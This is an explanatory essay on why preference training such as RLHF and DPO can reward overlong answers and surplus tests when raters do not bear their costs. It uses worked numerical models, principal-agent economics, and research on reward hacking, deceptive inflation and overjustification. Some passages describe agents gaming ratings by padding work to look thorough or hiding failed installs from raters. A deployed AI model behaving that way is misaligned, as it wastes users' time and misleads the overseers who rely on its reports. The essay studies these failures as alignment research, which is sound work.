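# Why preference training can favour long answers and too many tests when raters do not see the cost

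## How preference training works and which costs raters do not bear

Preference training adjusts a language model to match people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard part of training chat assistants and coding tools. The raters who make these judgements usually do not pay for the output, wait for it or depend on it afterwards, so their ratings may reward more thoroughness than is worthwhile. A model trained on such ratings would tend to write overly long answers and too many tests for its code.

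Suppose a rater compares two correct fixes for the same software bug. One comes with two automated tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should, and the other comes with fifteen. The rater, who will never have to merge or maintain the code, reads both fixes without running them and picks the one with fifteen tests. It is hard to call that a mistake, because the fix works and the extra tests suggest care. But a developer who adopts it has thirteen more tests to read, run and keep up to date, and the training data includes none of that work because it records only which fix the rater chose.

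### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method of preference training comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built the InstructGPT models from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced a model that could follow instructions, and preference training started from that model.

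For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Every pair within a ranking counted as one comparison, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36. Raters could mark two answers as tied, but the researchers dropped ties before training. If one rater calls the two bug fixes equal and another slightly prefers the one with extra tests, only the second judgement is used, and it counts as a full vote. Some teams also ask raters how strongly they prefer one output. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, even projects that collected such grades have reduced them to a plain win or loss for training.

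Next comes the reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number, r, for any answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, ties these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. If raters chose the fifteen-test fix in 60 out of 100 otherwise similar pairs, the best-fitting gap would be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points in favour of the extra tests. The reward model would learn the same gap whether the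 extra tests had real value to a developer or raters favoured them only because they did not have to maintain them.

This problem comes from how raters judge outputs, not from the formula itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result that if raters saw everything that happened and chose as the formula assumes, unlimited comparisons would reveal the true value of every outcome, up to a constant that does not affect what the model should do. Real raters observe only part of an output and choose based on what that part leads them to believe about the whole. They can miss a cost, or see it and give it little weight because someone else will bear it.

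In the last step the reward model stands in for the raters. The model in training, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer and π_start(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before this step. The subtracted part is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Ouyang and colleagues added it to keep the policy from over-optimising, that is, from chasing high scores that no longer go with good answers. They set β, the weight of the penalty, to 0.02. It would be easy to mistake this for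 a charge on long or expensive outputs, but it charges only for departure from the starting model. If the starting model would have written the same fifteen tests just as readily, they cost nothing under this term, however many hours they later take from a developer.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. DPO treats the policy's own probabilities as an implied reward and trains the policy on the recorded pairs with a classification-style loss. It addresses the same optimisation problem with the same data, so any cost that raters left out of their choices is also missing from DPO's training signal.

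RLHF and related methods are now one part of a longer training process. According to Lambert, developers also train models to imitate good answers and, more recently, use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as comparison with the known answer to a maths problem, replaces the reward model. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until a task is done, and all of these methods can influence its behaviour.

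### Who pays for an output

InstructGPT's raters were contractors whom OpenAI found through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They had not written most of the prompts and, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, could not see where anyone would use the answers. They scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it made things up, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They were not asked whether the answer was longer than it needed to be.

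However, the instructions for the final evaluations listed "not giving overly long or rambling answers" among the marks of a helpful output. So a company can tell raters to consider a cost that they do not bear. How well that works is an empirical question, and raters have to weigh this instruction against others in a long document, including those on truthfulness and harmlessness.

The companies that train models know that long answers burden users and developers. The April 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guide to how its models should behave, warns against redundant text because users spend time waiting for it and reading it, and because developers generally pay by the token (the fragment of a word in which models read and write). OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August 2026. Unnecessary code creates further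 burdens.

| Cost | Who pays it | Does a typical rater feel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The developer who pays by the token, or the model's provider under a flat subscription | No |
| Waiting | The user | Rarely, since the answers are often ready when the task opens |
| Reading | The user | Partly: the rater reads too, but for pay and without needing the answer |
| Code review | The developer who has to approve the change | Only if the rating task demands a real review |
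| Running the tests | The project that pays for the machines, and the developers who wait for results | No, unless the rater runs them |
| Maintenance | Whoever changes the code in later months and years | No, because it comes after the rating |

A cost that falls on someone but barely moves the rating is a hidden cost. The six differ in how well they hide.

Reading time is the burden most visible to raters. Someone who has to rank nine answers has good reason to resent the long ones, and InstructGPT's answers were limited to 1,000 tokens, short enough to read in full. A coding agent can produce far more than that in one task, much of it in the background, and Lang and colleagues point out that people need more time to evaluate everything a model does as the tasks grow. A rater who skims avoids most of the reading but still sees that the output is long.

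Lambert observes that since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, users can take a fast reply as a sign of a less intelligent model, even though they want answers sooner. If raters react the same way, they could even rate slower answers higher.

Reviewing tests takes more work than the line count suggests, because a passing test may prove very little. Programmers often write tests with mocks, which imitate other parts of the system, and such a test is informative only if the mock behaves like the part it replaces. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) therefore advises developers to check how agent-written tests use mocks. Someone has to do this for each test, but a rater who looks only at whether the tests pass avoids that work.

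Maintenance is the burden raters are least able to see, because it has not happened yet when they give their rating. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) explains why this burden lasts. Adding a test is a largely self-contained job, but changing or deleting one later means working out what it was supposed to check and why that should change. The person doing this often did not write the test. The paper cites earlier research which found that design faults in tests are usually present from the first version and rarely go away, so everyone who later works on the test has to deal with them again. It also cites a finding that human developers do most of the upkeep on agent-generated files. However, those files were maintained less often than human-written ones, which suggests a lighter burden, and a test that nobody ever needs to change adds only the time it takes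 to run.

Many applications also collect preference data from their own users, who choose between two answers or press a thumbs-up button. These users have waited for the answer and read it, so they may well judge length better than contractors do. But they have much the same difficulty judging tests, because they rate the code on the day it arrives, before they have had to maintain the tests.

### Long and too long

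Long outputs can still be good. The same Model Spec calls for thorough, detailed answers and finished work rather than fragments. One of its examples is a request to list every week between late November 2023 and early May 2024. The right answer runs to more than twenty lines, and an answer that declines to write them all out counts as a violation. Another example is a question about the capital of France. An answer that discusses the country's history, cuisine and architecture before naming Paris is too long, even though it is much shorter than the list of weeks.

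The two cases differ in how the value of the next piece of text compares with its cost, which economists call marginal benefit and marginal cost. Verbosity is length beyond the point where more text is worth its cost to the user. Over-testing is writing or running tests beyond the point where the next test is worth its cost, including every cost in the table, whoever bears it. Neither definition sets a fixed number of words or tests. Verbosity is a fault in an output, whereas length bias is a fault in the human or automated judge, a tendency to score longer outputs higher when their content is no better.

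The right number of tests can vary widely, as some invented figures show. Suppose each extra test takes ten minutes of people's time over its life, counting review, waiting and upkeep, and a fault that slips through takes five hours to track down. The next test is then worth writing if it has better than a 1 in 30 chance of catching a fault that the existing tests would miss. In the opening case, a test that reproduces the bug meets that threshold easily, and a test of the nearest boundary case probably does too. A twelfth test that sends slightly different input down the same path through the code probably does not. If the bug were in a payments system where a missed fault takes up 500 hours, the threshold would drop to 1 in 3,000, and fifteen tests might be too few.

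Nobody can detect over-testing just by counting tests. A rater who prefers fifteen tests to two could be overlooking a cost or could be right about the benefit, and the recorded choice is the same in both cases. Preferences for longer text are ambiguous in the same way. In *A Long Way to Go*, a study of why RLHF lengthens outputs, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that optimising for length may be legitimate, because a longer answer can be more informative.

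### Four claims that need separate evidence

The case against preference training rests on four linked claims. The first is that raters give too little weight to the burden an output places on other people. The second is that reward models fitted to the raters' choices learn to score outputs higher for being longer. The third is that optimising a policy against such a reward model strengthens that preference. The fourth is that the same applies to the number of tests.

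Each claim could be true and the next one false, so each needs its own evidence. Testing whether raters neglect cost requires either varying an output's length while holding its content fixed, or making raters bear the cost and seeing whether their choices change. A reward model trained on careless ratings might still learn mostly to reward quality, if quality drove most of the choices. The KL penalty might keep the policy close to its original length even when the reward model scores longer answers higher, although Singhal and colleagues found that outputs grew longer in all three settings they tried.

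The InstructGPT paper gives an early account of how raters' preferences may pass through the reward model into a model's answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and went through the many factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one can know. Raters may then have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The explanation is plausible, but they ran no experiment to isolate the cause. The example is also only a partial match for the argument about hidden costs, which depends on raters favouring costly answers without an instruction that pushes them to do so.

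The step from long answers to excess tests is the part of this argument most easily assumed without checking. Padding in text only takes up space, but a redundant test might later catch a bug. Many software projects require tests, and a coding agent may also write them to check its own work. An agent that writes many tests may have learned this from raters who never had to maintain them, or it may be following the project's rules.

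## What training optimises when a cost is missing from the ratings

The harm from a hidden cost depends on how much of it the rater misses. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate this, but it isn't evidence about real raters.

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug and adds n tests. The tests are worth 12 ln(1 + n) to the user, where ln is the natural logarithm, and each one costs the user 2 in review, waiting and upkeep:

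true value = 12 ln(1 + n) − 2n

The logarithm makes each test worth less than the one before. The first adds 8.3, the fifth 2.2 and the sixth 1.8. Each test costs 2, so the user does best with five.

The rater sees the whole benefit but feels only a share s of the cost:

rated value = 12 ln(1 + n) − 2sn

This peaks where the benefit of slightly more testing, 12/(1 + n), equals the cost the rater feels, 2s. Solving for n gives n = 6/s − 1.

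| Share of the cost felt (s) | Best-rated number of tests | Rated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 18.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.25 | 23 | 26.6 | −7.9 |

A fix with no tests has a true value and a rated value of zero. The true value turns negative at the eighteenth test, and the best-rated fix has at least that many tests once raters feel less than about a third of the cost. So when raters feel a quarter of the cost, the fix they like best leaves the user worse off than a fix with no tests.

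Slight neglect does far less damage. A rater who feels 90% of the cost prefers between five and six tests, and the user loses less than 0.1, because the tests just past the optimum are nearly worth their cost. If s is the share of the cost the rater feels, the loss is 12(1/s − 1 − ln(1/s)), which is small when s is close to 1 and rises steeply as s falls. To judge the harm, it is therefore necessary to know how much of the cost raters miss.

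The model also makes two simplifications that affect the answer. First, it assumes that the benefit keeps growing with every added test. If every test after the eighth were worthless and raters knew it, a rater who felt any cost at all would never want a ninth. Second, the model leaves out overjustification, where an agent gives up real value to make good work visible to a rater who would otherwise underrate it.

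### From rated values to comparisons

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the rated values, multiplied by 0.1, into choices between outputs. The multiplier sets how reliably a rater picks the output with the higher rated value.

With s = 0.25, a fix with 11 tests has a rated value of 24.3 and a fix with five has 19.0. The scaled gap is 0.53, so the rater picks the 11 tests about 63% of the time, although five would be better for the user. A rater who felt the full cost would pick the 11 tests only 41% of the time. The rater picks 23 tests over none 93% of the time, although the user would be better off with none.

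Collecting more comparisons from the same raters does not help, because it brings the reward model's scores closer to the rated values, which are the wrong target. Adding careful raters helps only in proportion to their share of the raters. If half of the raters feel the full cost and half feel a quarter of it, the fitted scores are close to those of a single rater who feels 62.5% of it, and the best-rated fix has between eight and nine tests.

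A cost missing from the ratings can distort training only if it differs between the outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. If both fixes take an hour to merge, for example, raters can ignore that hour.

### How far the KL penalty holds the policy back

The best policy under the KL penalty has an exact formula:

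π(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), so probability shifts from low-scoring outputs to high-scoring ones, and a smaller β makes the shift larger. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

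Suppose the starting model writes 5 tests 80% of the time, 11 tests 15% of the time and 23 tests 5% of the time. The reward is the scaled rated value with s = 0.25.

| Policy | 5 tests | 11 tests | 23 tests | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 15% | 5% | 10.0 |
| β = 1 | 69% | 22% | 9% | 8.9 |
| β = 0.1 | under 1% | 23% | 77% | −4.2 |
| β = 0.02 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% | −7.9 |

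A strong penalty preserves most of the starting model's good behaviour, while a weak one lets training strongly favour outputs whose cost is missing from the ratings. The last row uses the β that OpenAI chose for InstructGPT, but it does not estimate the effect in that model. The example allows only three outputs and assumes that training reaches the optimum, which a real run may never do.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the two extremes of optimisation, where the policy either stays at the starting model or always gives the highest-scoring output that the starting model could produce. In between, training favours a change more when it raises the rating more. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of writing five tests rather than none by 6.7, but the odds of writing 23 rather than five by only 2.1. Since the larger shift helps the user and the smaller one hurts, moderate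 optimisation can do good even with a flawed reward, at least if the starting model writes too few tests.

### When the ratings leave the cost out entirely

If raters feel none of the cost, the rated value has no peak and rises with every extra test. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this case in general terms in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A human cares about L attributes of the world and would like more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

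Their first theorem says that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could give up a little more of it, use the freed resources on something the proxy includes, and score higher. They point out that this need not be a bad outcome, since the floor might be acceptable.

The second theorem gives the conditions for a very bad one. However low a level of utility one names, optimising the proxy will eventually push the human below it if two things are true:

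- The states that are both achievable and at least as good as any given level must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy must have a low enough floor.

The first condition typically comes from diminishing returns. For instance, it holds if the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and some technical requirements are met. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens if they reward any other pair.

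Tests fit this framework if we treat their cost as the loss of a good, the developer's free time. The worked example with s = 0 then meets the first condition, because tests eventually take more time than they are worth and nobody can create free time without limit. The outcome for the user depends on the floor. If something stops the agent at 10 tests, the user still gains 8.8. With a limit of 30 tests the user loses 18.8, and with a limit of 100 the user loses about 145.

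Real preference training meets only some of the theorem's conditions. Developers' time is limited, and extra tests bring diminishing returns. But the theorem also requires the proxy to omit an attribute entirely, and the ratings include the cost if raters feel even a little of it. The best-rated number of tests is then finite, though it may still be far too large. At s = 0.05 it is 119 tests, with a true value of about −181.

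Maintenance work comes closest to being left out of the ratings entirely, because it happens after the rating. Reading time can affect ratings, because readers eventually notice bloat. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 language models. Using text rules, they detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%, though the rules missed roughly four out of five requests of either kind. People who asked for brevity more often in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings, so the ratings reflect at least some of the reading time. Longer answers still earned higher ratings on average, but the median answer was only 57 words long, which makes this a weak test of whether readers object to bloat.

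Length may also cause readers problems that they don't connect to the answer they have just rated. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that students showed less understanding and more renewed confusion after longer replies from an AI tutor. The study did not vary length experimentally, and students who were already struggling may have received longer explanations.

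The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues without limit. The KL penalty, the end of the training run and caps on output length all prevent that. A developer can also delete surplus tests or refuse to merge them, which limits how far utility can fall. "Arbitrarily low utility" is therefore not a forecast for a coding assistant. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most reported cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, are benign. They also prove, in a related model, that limiting an AI's capability by the right amount can produce valuable outcomes even with a flawed objective.

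Companies can also change the proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human can get steady improvement by regularly updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most, provided the robot moves slowly and does not waste resources. This works only if the updates add what was missing. If the same kind of rater answered the same question again, the new ratings would still leave out maintenance.

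Their other remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain. For tests, that could mean training only on comparisons between fixes that take equal effort to maintain. The KL penalty does not do this, because it does not include the developer's time.

### Paying workers for what is easy to measure

Economists had studied a similar problem in human workers thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how a principal, such as an employer, should pay an agent whose job has several parts when only some of them are easy to measure. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on the basic skills the tests cover and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

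In their model the agent divides effort between tasks at a personal cost, and the principal pays a rate α for measured performance. Take two tasks, of which the principal can measure only the first. If the measurement is exact, or the agent does not mind risk, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ measures how strongly work on one task raises the agent's cost of working on the other, and C₂₂ measures how fast the cost of working on the unmeasured task rises as the agent does more of it. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, C₁₂ is positive and the principal should pay less than the measured task is worth. For example, if B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. The best rate can be negative even for a task that the principal values.

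Sometimes it is best to offer no incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care and helpfulness are not. If the job is worthless without any care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price, because a bonus for speed would draw all of the contractor's effort into finishing on time. This conclusion depends on their assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and will then divide their time as the customer wishes.

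*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the lesson to AI. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge, so its designers may need to weaken the reward for speed. A larger β has a comparable effect in preference training because it weakens the influence of everything the reward model scores. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also describes alignment as a principal-agent problem, in which similar regularisation weakens the AI's response to its reward.

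Comparing a language model to a self-interested worker seems reasonable for predicting which way training pushes, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely even if the model has no self-interest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that human agents bring their own goals to a contract, whereas an AI's designers set its goal. They argue that a conflict still arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system then acts to do well by the reward. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) make a weaker assumption, that a model behaves as if it were maximising some mixture of its reward and the designer's true objective, and they suggest ways to test whether it does.

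The analogy is weaker in explaining why the neglected task suffers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent has limited attention and tires, so more of one task means less of another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes such tasks as substitutes. A coding agent that writes 23 tests uses up someone else's time, but it has not necessarily put less effort into the fix. Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples fits better. In it, factory workers paid by the piece take poor care of shared machines because they are paid for output and the owner bears the cost of the wear.

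They also use their theory to explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. In their theory, independent contractors own the assets they work with and bear any gain or loss in the assets' value. For a freelance writer, these assets presumably include a reputation, which padding could damage. A model in preference training is more like a staff reporter paid by the word, because it is rewarded for output and has no stake in what happens to the codebase afterwards.

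Human contracts also have unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid to carry boxes across a room who finds a vase in the way. The contract does not mention the vase, but the worker walks around it, knowing they would be blamed or have to pay if they broke it. Similarly, a programmer hired to fix one bug would probably understand that the client does not want 23 tests. A language model may have learned such norms from human text, but training can still weaken them if violating them earns higher scores.

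Wang and Huang use the multitask model to define a distortion index for each aspect of quality, which is the aspect's weight in the AI model's behaviour divided by its weight for the designer. If the scores favour length and the designer wants brevity, length gets an index above 1, and they predict that the AI model will write too much. The index is more reliable for ranking aspects than for telling whether one gets too much effort, because effort is limited in the multitask model and an aspect with an index of 1.1 could still lose effort to one with an index of 10. They also prove that evaluations cover a shrinking share of quality as an agent gains more tools. The proof assumes, plausibly for coding agents, that the number of aspects of quality grows with the number of pairs of tools, while spending on evaluation grows more slowly.

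### Misjudging the cost and never being asked about it

Two raters might pick the fix with 23 tests for different reasons. One tries to choose what is best for the developer but mistakenly underestimates the upkeep. The other takes "Which is better?" to mean "Which is more thorough?" and answers that correctly, so the fault is in the question rather than the rater.

Comparison data may not distinguish them, and it can hide other differences too. A rater might feel the whole cost but think tests are four times as valuable as they are. The rated value is then 48 ln(1 + n) − 2n, which is four times the rated value at s = 0.25 and so also peaks at 23 tests. If this rater's choices are also noisy enough to offset the factor of four, the probabilities match in every comparison. No amount of such data could then show whether the rater had missed a cost or overrated a benefit.

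Checking whether raters are consistent would not solve this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive" or "actionable". A rater who always reads it as "informative" will give the same answers on a retest. Those answers are real preferences, but about something other than what the developer meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question when raters interpret it differently, and screening raters or giving them less weight when they have no real preference.

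Even when raters are asked about length, their ratings may leave out its cost. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open preference dataset, raters place each answer on a scale from succinct to verbose, given what the prompt requested. An answer can get the most verbose score because it is repetitive or because it is full of useful insight, so the scale measures length relative to the prompt but not whether that length was worthwhile. The benchmark in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the cost. It defines a minimal sufficient answer as the shortest one that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient, and treats anything longer as excess.

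An experiment could show whether the original question left out maintenance or the raters misjudged how much work it would take. Researchers could show the same fixes to the same raters and ask which one they would rather maintain for two years. If the raters switched to fewer tests, the original question had probably left maintenance out. If they did not, the researchers could tell them how many hours each fix would take to maintain. If the raters switched then, that would suggest they had misjudged the work. Raters who still wanted 23 tests might believe that the tests were worth it.

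Asking a better question helps when raters answered the wrong one, and giving them better information helps when they misjudged. Developers can also leave the ratings alone and subtract the missing cost from the reward, as a length penalty does for text. In the worked example with s = 0.25, subtracting 1.5 per test would bring the best-scoring number of tests back to five, but developers would need to know s to set that amount.

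People value tests mainly as a means to working software, but a reward model may learn to value them for their own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a common way of learning rewards from choices can give the means some of the value that belongs to the end. In their example, an agent has to pass through a step with a small penalty to reach a large reward that it can collect only rarely. If the learned reward gives the step even a twentieth of the final reward, the agent can score best by staying at that step forever. Their proof covers only this three-state example, although they expect the problem to arise more widely. A coding agent can finish a task only once but can always add another test, so a reward model that treated tests as good in themselves could favour too many even if its raters had weighed every cost correctly.

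## Why showing extra work pays when raters cannot check it

Raters can reward surplus work even when they experience all its drawbacks. Two coding agents might fix the same bug and check their fixes equally well. One deletes its checks and submits a short, clean change, while the other keeps every check as a permanent test. A rater who sees only the submitted code can't tell whether the first agent checked anything. If the rater suspects that it didn't, they may prefer the second fix despite the clutter, and training on such choices teaches a model to display its effort.

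### What raters see and what they believe

Lang and colleagues model this problem by separating what happens from what the rater sees. Each run of an agent has a true value to the human, G. The rater sees only observations of the run, such as a log file, and two different runs can produce the same log. The rater forms a belief by assigning a probability to each run that might have produced the log, and G_obs is the expected value under that belief. The rater then chooses between logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs in place of G.

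This rater knows exactly what each run would be worth, including the nuisance of reading a long log, but not which run took place.

Standard RLHF leaves out the rater's belief and fits a reward as though the rater had seen everything. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes this as using the wrong model of the rater's beliefs and hoping for the best. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted reward matches G_obs up to a constant. Training therefore favours the policy whose work looks best on average, which is the one with the highest J_obs (the average of G_obs over its runs), although the human wants the one with the highest J (the average of G).

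The rater can get the value of a run wrong in two directions:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues average these errors over a policy's runs and compare the result with that of the policy that is truly best for the human. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the best policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than the best policy's. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but the human loses too much in exchange for the information.

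One of their examples is a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could describe the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. Going through the work in detail for the whole hour would tell the advisor more, but leave no time for planning. In the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, gave Daniel Filan the example of a child who has to clean the house and keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents will notice. This takes longer and gets in the way of the television.

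Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Emmons told Filan that they wanted the definitions to cover behaviour an agent had found by trial and error, without making any claim about its reasoning.

Their main result, Theorem 4.5, applies when each state of the world always produces the same observation. In that case, a policy that maximises J_obs but is not best for the human must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best for the human but does not maximise J_obs.

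For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that training favours has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so this difference must be larger for it, which means that it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality, in which training can favour a worse policy only if the error in its favour grows by at least as much as the true value falls.

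The theorem describes the result of ideal training, with unlimited data and a rater who follows the choice formula exactly. Lang and colleagues extend it to direct preference optimisation. The theorem does not show how often the two policies differ in practice. They would not differ if raters always judged the value of a run correctly, but Emmons points out that even a perfect reasoner may lack the evidence needed to judge correctly.

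### A log that nobody wants to read

In an example from Appendix B of the paper, an agent installs Python on a user's computer. It can then stop, install NumPy (a library for numerical work) with default settings, or install NumPy with a verbose flag. A default install logs nothing if it succeeds and an error if it fails. A successful verbose install produces a long, accurate log that the human would rather not see.

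A successful NumPy install is worth 5 and a failed one −1, and a successful verbose install loses r for its unwanted log. The install succeeds with probability p. When the log does not mention NumPy, the rater believes with probability p_default that the agent installed it quietly, and otherwise that the agent skipped it. Leaving out the value of Python, which is the same in every case, the true values are:

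- stop: 0
- default install: 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1
- verbose install: (5 − r)p − (1 − p) = p(6 − r) − 1

The human is best served by the default install whenever p is above 1/6 and the verbose log is at all annoying. The rater's estimates are different:

- stop: 5 × p_default
- default install: 5p × p_default − (1 − p)
- verbose install: p(6 − r) − 1

The verbose install gets its true value because its log leaves nothing to guess. The default install can never get the best rating unless success is certain, since its successes look the same as stopping and its failures look worse. Training therefore comes down to a choice between stopping and verbose logging. Verbose logging wins when p(6 − r) − 1 is greater than 5 × p_default, which gives the threshold

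p_default < (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3.

| Action after installing Python | True value | Rated value, p_default = 0.1 | Rated value, p_default = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Default install | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Verbose install | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training favours verbose logging if the rater is sceptical, and not installing NumPy at all if the rater is trusting. A sceptical rater's dislike of the log does little to prevent this. With p_default at 0.1, verbose logging gets the best rating as long as r is below 3, so training could favour it even if the log cancelled more than half the value of a successful install.

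Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training a reward model on the choice probabilities of a synthetic rater. Naive training led to verbose logging at 0.1 and stopping at 0.9. They then changed the training to account for the rater's belief, so that a low rating for a silent log could reflect suspicion rather than dislike of quiet installs. This version led to the default install in both cases.

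The experiment used toy environments with a handful of states and involved no human raters or language models, so it confirms the algebra but can't show how large the effect is in real training.

The correction also requires a model of what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs vary between people and that nobody has a belief about every detail of a complex system. They prove that small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the learned values, provided that the rater's choices would determine those values if the beliefs were known exactly. Li and colleagues object that someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which does not work for open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model to read the agent's full record and expose deception, and they penalise the agent when a verifier confirms it. That could discourage an agent from hiding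 a failure, but the penalty would not remove the incentive for overjustification, because a verbose log is not deceptive.

Overjustification can lead to useless work as well as unwanted logs. In a companion example, the agent can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, and can hide any error message. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the install has only a 10% chance of working, a visible attempt is worth −3.5 on average, so the agent should not try. But a rater who sees no mention of CUDA, and is 90% sure a failure was hidden, values the silence at −5.4. Naive training therefore leads the agent to try an install that will probably fail, because a visible attempt looks better to the rater than a suspected hidden failure.

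### From install logs to tests and explanations

Lang and colleagues did not study tests or long answers, so applying their results to them is an inference. The simplest version of the NumPy example, in which the install always succeeds, suggests a rule. Let V be the value of a piece of work, b the rater's belief that the agent did it when nothing shows it, and c the cost of showing it. Showing the work raises the rating when

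c < (1 − b)V

The right-hand side is the value lost to the rater's doubt. If raters feel only a share s of the cost, the left-hand side becomes sc, so hidden costs make overjustification more likely.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has checked its fix and that the check is worth an hour to the developer. Raters believe that half of all fixes without visible tests have been checked this way, so without tests they value the fix at 30 minutes less than it is worth. Each test the agent keeps takes ten minutes to review and maintain and, for simplicity, has no later use. If raters count all of that time, the agent gets a better rating by keeping up to two tests than by keeping none, provided the tests are enough to convince them. If raters count only a quarter of the time, the same is true for up to eleven tests.

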